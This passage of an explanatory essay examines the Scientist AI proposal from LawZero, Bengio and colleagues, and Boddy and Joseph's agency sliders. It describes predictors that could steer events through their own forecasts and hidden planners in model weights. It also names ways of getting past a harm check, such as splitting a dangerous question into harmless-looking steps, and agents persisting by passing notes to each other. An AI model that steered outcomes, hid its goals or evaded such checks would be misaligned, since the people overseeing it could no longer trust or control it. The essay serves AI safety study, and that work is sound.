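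A made-up example shows why the source matters. Suppose a drug has a 50 percent chance of working. The probability that its manufacturer would announce success is 0.95 if the drug works and 0.90 if it doesn't, so the announcement raises the probability that it works only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51 percent. For an independent laboratory, the corresponding probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, so its report alone would raise the probability that the drug works to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89 percent. If the data recorded "the drug works" as a fact in both cases, this difference would be lost.

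Contextualisation should also stop the Predictor from picking up the writers' goals. A base model learns to continue a letter from a tenant who wants to stop an eviction. The Predictor has to explain why the tenant wrote it, and the tenant's wish to stay is part of the explanation.

However, the Predictor will still be able to predict what a tenant would write. Bengio and colleagues argue that it can keep all the predictive power of a language model, since a user can ask how likely a given writer is to use each possible next word. By asking enough of these questions, someone could recreate every character that a base model can play. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest letting the public ask only about facts, not about what an agent such as an expert chemist would do.

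Contextualisation also has a list of requirements but no finished method yet, and it isn't always obvious whether a statement should count as a verified fact or a claim. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, but they also want published scientific theories to be treated as claims.

### Training that ignores consequences

Even an accurate predictor can have a reason to interfere with events. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose, then plays badly for Brazil to make sure it does. To avoid rewarding such behaviour, the designers require consequence invariance, which means that training must not reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of the effects of its answers.

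This rules out reinforcement learning based on results in the world, along with some ordinary engineering practices. Suppose a developer publishes forecasts from two saved versions of the Predictor for a year and keeps the one with the better record. If one version's forecasts tended to cause the events they predicted, that version would probably have the better record, and the developer would unintentionally select for interference. Bengio and colleagues therefore let the choice between versions depend only on the fixed training data. Events after release can still be added to the data for a later training run, as ordinary observations. A company that sold access to the Predictor might find this restrictive, because it could not keep whichever version its customers liked best.

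The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. It is trained on questions such as "if you published the figure q, how likely would this event be?", but training never rewards it for the effects of publishing a figure. Sometimes either of two forecasts would come true if published, as with the bank that fails only if depositors expect it to. The scaffold then chooses between them by an explicit rule, such as preferring the less harmful one.

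Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, by swapping futures that were equally likely beforehand. If training favours neither future, the swap should make no difference. Their example is a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. The published forecast influences the movement, so any forecast between 25 and 75 percent for "up" turns out to be accurate. A Predictor could steer the number towards 10 by forecasting 75 percent whenever it is below 10 and 25 percent whenever it is above, and nobody could fault its accuracy. But up and down are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy

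Q(up | the number is z) = 1 − Q(up | the number is −z).

The steering Predictor breaks this rule because it forecasts 75 percent at both 5 and −5. A Predictor that steered towards 0 would forecast 25 percent at 5 and 75 percent at −5, which the rule allows. Consequence invariance therefore prevents some kinds of steering but not others, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They require consequence invariance only of the training process, because a partly trained Predictor will make lopsided errors anyway.

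### Withholding a harmful answer

An honest Predictor would also give honest answers to someone planning a poisoning, so the scaffold checks each answer before releasing it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin.

1. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that it will.
2. The scaffold asks how likely a harm on the designers' list would be if the user saw this figure. The answer is 30 percent.
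3. The scaffold asks how likely the same harm would be if it released nothing.
4. The increase in risk is above the permitted threshold, so the user gets no prediction.

Bengio and colleagues measure the increase in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). In the table below, the 30 percent figure comes from LawZero, and the other probabilities and the threshold of 0.5 are invented.

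| Situation | Harm if released | Harm if withheld | Increase in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user has no other source | 30% | 1% | 3.7 | Withheld |
| Many textbooks contain the recipe | 30% | 29% | 0.05 | Released |
| The answer makes a very rare disaster ten times as likely | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 2.3 | Withheld |

The check counts only the harm that the answer adds, so the system might discuss a toxin that anyone can look up. Using log-odds makes the check sensitive to rare disasters. The check also relies on it being safe not to answer, which would be false if a doctor urgently needed to know which antidote works.

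A user could try to get around the check by splitting the question into steps that each look harmless, as Llama did with the forbidden bank transfer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk, and leave it to whoever deploys the system to show that this won't happen.

### Why a dangerous Predictor should be rare

Because the Predictor also estimates the harm, the check would be useless if the Predictor consistently understated it. The main result of the 2026 paper is about how likely this is. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even with the check in place, using it raises the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering. They prove that

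P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

If a very large number of Predictors with random weights were grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, R would be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

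The proof takes only a few lines, and its result depends on C and R being small. Nobody can compute either directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because training never rewards a Predictor for causing the harm, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident.

Their argument about R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose the Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 healthy users might require it to approve 100 bad replies to each of them, which is 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1 percent of Predictors make any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

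0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence, but the intuition depends heavily on it. A Predictor that underestimated the harm of flattery might approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason, and the share of such Predictors could be much closer to 1 percent than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The program that ranked hospital patients by predicted cost made the same kind of error about a huge number of people because of one bad assumption. The paper's appendix allows for this problem, since the argument for a small R can fail if the network can make the harmful errors with little effect on its training score. Training must also include plenty of questions about harm, so a general blind spot should worsen that score, but nobody has measured by how much.

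The argument needs some further conditions:

- Nobody has rigged the data or the starting assumptions to favour a harmful outcome.
- The ideal answers would themselves keep the system safe. If nothing in the data suggests that a chemical is poisonous, an honest Predictor will not warn about it.
- The designers have listed the right harms.

Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result for readers who doubt that C is small. With unlimited computation, the Predictor's answers approach the ideal ones, and the system becomes as safe as it would be with the ideal answers.

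A Predictor might also contain knowledge that never appears in its answers. Bengio argued in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The 2026 paper, however, treats the problem as only partly solved. A hidden planner in the weights would either show up in the Explainer's statements or cause a coordinated pattern of errors, so the argument again depends on such patterns being rare.

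### The classifier that plays chess

One critic of the 2025 proposal doubted that there is a sharp line between systems with goals and systems without them. Anyone could train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality. If a program then plays the highest-rated move, the classifier has become a chess player, although nothing inside it has changed.

A defender of the proposal replied that whether a system becomes an agent depends on how training selected its outputs. A capable system trained for years to raise a company's share price, taking many actions every second, would almost certainly become a powerful agent. Today's language models, trained by reinforcement learning on shorter tasks, are a much less extreme case. A system scored only on its answers, regardless of their effects, is the least likely to become an agent. The defender accepted that these differences are a matter of degree,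 and that training could still produce an agent by accident.

We can also ask whether a system's answers depend on what people will do with them. Suppose you want to lose a chess game and plan to play whichever move the system rates lowest. An honest classifier will still rate the moves accurately, which helps you lose. A system that wanted to win and knew your plan would give the best move the lowest rating. The Predictor is supposed to behave like the honest classifier.

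The critic is still right about the combination. The classifier and the program that plays its favourite move together form a chess player, and the Predictor can become part of an agent the same way. Suppose a scaffold has to get a traveller to the airport and submits these statements:

| Statement | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|
| If the program books a taxi now, the traveller will catch the flight | 0.62 |
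| If the program books the 9:15 train, the traveller will catch the flight | 0.81 |
| If the program waits an hour, the traveller will catch the flight | 0.10 |

The scaffold books the train, and submits new statements to the Predictor if the railway cancels it. The combined system is goal-directed, even though every answer the Predictor gives is honest and nobody has changed its training.

Bengio and colleagues accept that a scaffold can make the whole system agentic. They would rather have goals written in code that people can inspect than hidden in a model's weights. LawZero is already researching agents built on the Predictor. Being able to read the goal helps, but people still can't tell from it everything the system might do to achieve it. If someone added "threaten the taxi firm" to the list of possible actions and it scored 0.95, only the harm check would stop the scaffold from choosing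 it.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that people have to commit to keeping the Predictor out of scaffolds and enforce that commitment, because no theorem about training can show that nobody will build one. It also criticises an earlier proof by Bengio and others about estimating harm, because the proof gives no guarantee if the correct theory is not among those the system considers. The accuracy part of the 2026 argument has a similar requirement. Bengio and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that language, mathematics and code can express every known scientific theory. That makes it plausible that the right theory is available, but a system with limited data and computing power may still not find it.

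The result doesn't cover misuse either. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists this among its limits, along with isolated honest mistakes and agents built on top of the Predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that access will need to be restricted and regulated.

### What experiments could show

The case for Scientist AI is still theoretical. The 2026 paper contains no results from a trained system. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the approach only requires changing the training objective and how the data is processed. But the Predictor would start from random weights, not from an existing language model, so building a competitive one would probably mean repeating some of the most expensive training.

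Bengio and colleagues suggest several tests:

- Ask about the same claim as a fact and as something a person said, and check that the Predictor treats the two questions differently.
- Rephrase or translate a question, and check that the answer stays the same.
- Train an existing language model further with the new objective and contextualised data, and see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.
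- Train many Predictors, group them by how close they are to the ideal answers, and search each group for dangerous ones.

Finding many dangerous Predictors in one group would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it, because the search could have missed them. The tests could fairly soon provide evidence on whether contextualisation works in small models, but much less evidence about a Predictor more capable than the people testing it.

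### Turning agency down

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, start from the kind of agents that companies already build, and propose to limit how agentic they are. They would measure three traits:

- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, regardless of what each task needs.
- **Independent operation** is how far it proceeds on its own assumptions without checking with people.
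- **Goal persistence** is how well it keeps to a goal when its first attempts fail.

For each trait, researchers would train one probe to read its level from the model's internal state and another to find a direction in which to push that state:

new state = old state + α × direction.

An operator would set a slider between −1 and 1, and a controller would adjust α until the reading matched. The idea builds on a 2024 dashboard by Yida Chen and colleagues, which lets people see and change a chatbot's internal representation of a user's age, gender, education and social status. An agent that runs critical infrastructure might get low settings for rigidity and independence but a high one for persistence, while a research assistant might get a higher setting for independence.

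Regulators could then require tests before release, set different limits for different industries, and ban systems above a fixed ceiling. Insurers could charge more to cover systems with high readings.

Boddy and Joseph's sliders would have a practical advantage over Scientist AI, because they would apply to existing models without requiring a new way of training them. But Boddy and Joseph have not tested the sliders, and some earlier results suggest they may be hard to build. Arghal and colleagues used probes to recover much of a grid from a model's internal state, but altering that state didn't change the model's moves. Boddy and Joseph would choose where to intervene by measuring the effect on behaviour, which should help.

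A more serious difficulty is that the sliders adjust one model, while some of these traits can come from the rest of the system. Agents that pass on their notes, as those in the Hugging Face attack did, could stick to a plan for days even if each one gave up easily. Limiting each model's persistence would not prevent this. The limit might also be hard to set, because the persistence that makes an agent reliable in a power station is the same trait that OpenAI noticed in the model behind most of that attack.

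### A property of the model or of the whole system?

The same Predictor could be used with very different goals around it.

| Arrangement | Goal the system pursues | Where the goal resides |
|---|---|---|
| A scientist asks the Predictor questions | None | The scientist may have one |
| The scaffold withholds harmful answers | Avoiding the listed harms | The scaffold's code |
| The Predictor checks the actions of an ordinary AI agent | The agent's goal, within limits | The agent's prompt or weights |
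| A scaffold carries out the action most likely to succeed | Whatever the user asked for | The user's request |

Even the version that withholds harmful answers is slightly goal-directed by the definition used here, because it chooses which answers to release based on their effects, as its designers intend.

A model can be free of goals in the sense that it favours no outcome of its own, whatever it is asked. This would be a property of its weights, and Scientist AI is a detailed but untested plan for achieving it. The whole system could still have goals, since a scaffold or a user can supply one in a few lines of code or text. But those goals would be easier to remove than goals in the weights, because changing the code or the request would be enough.
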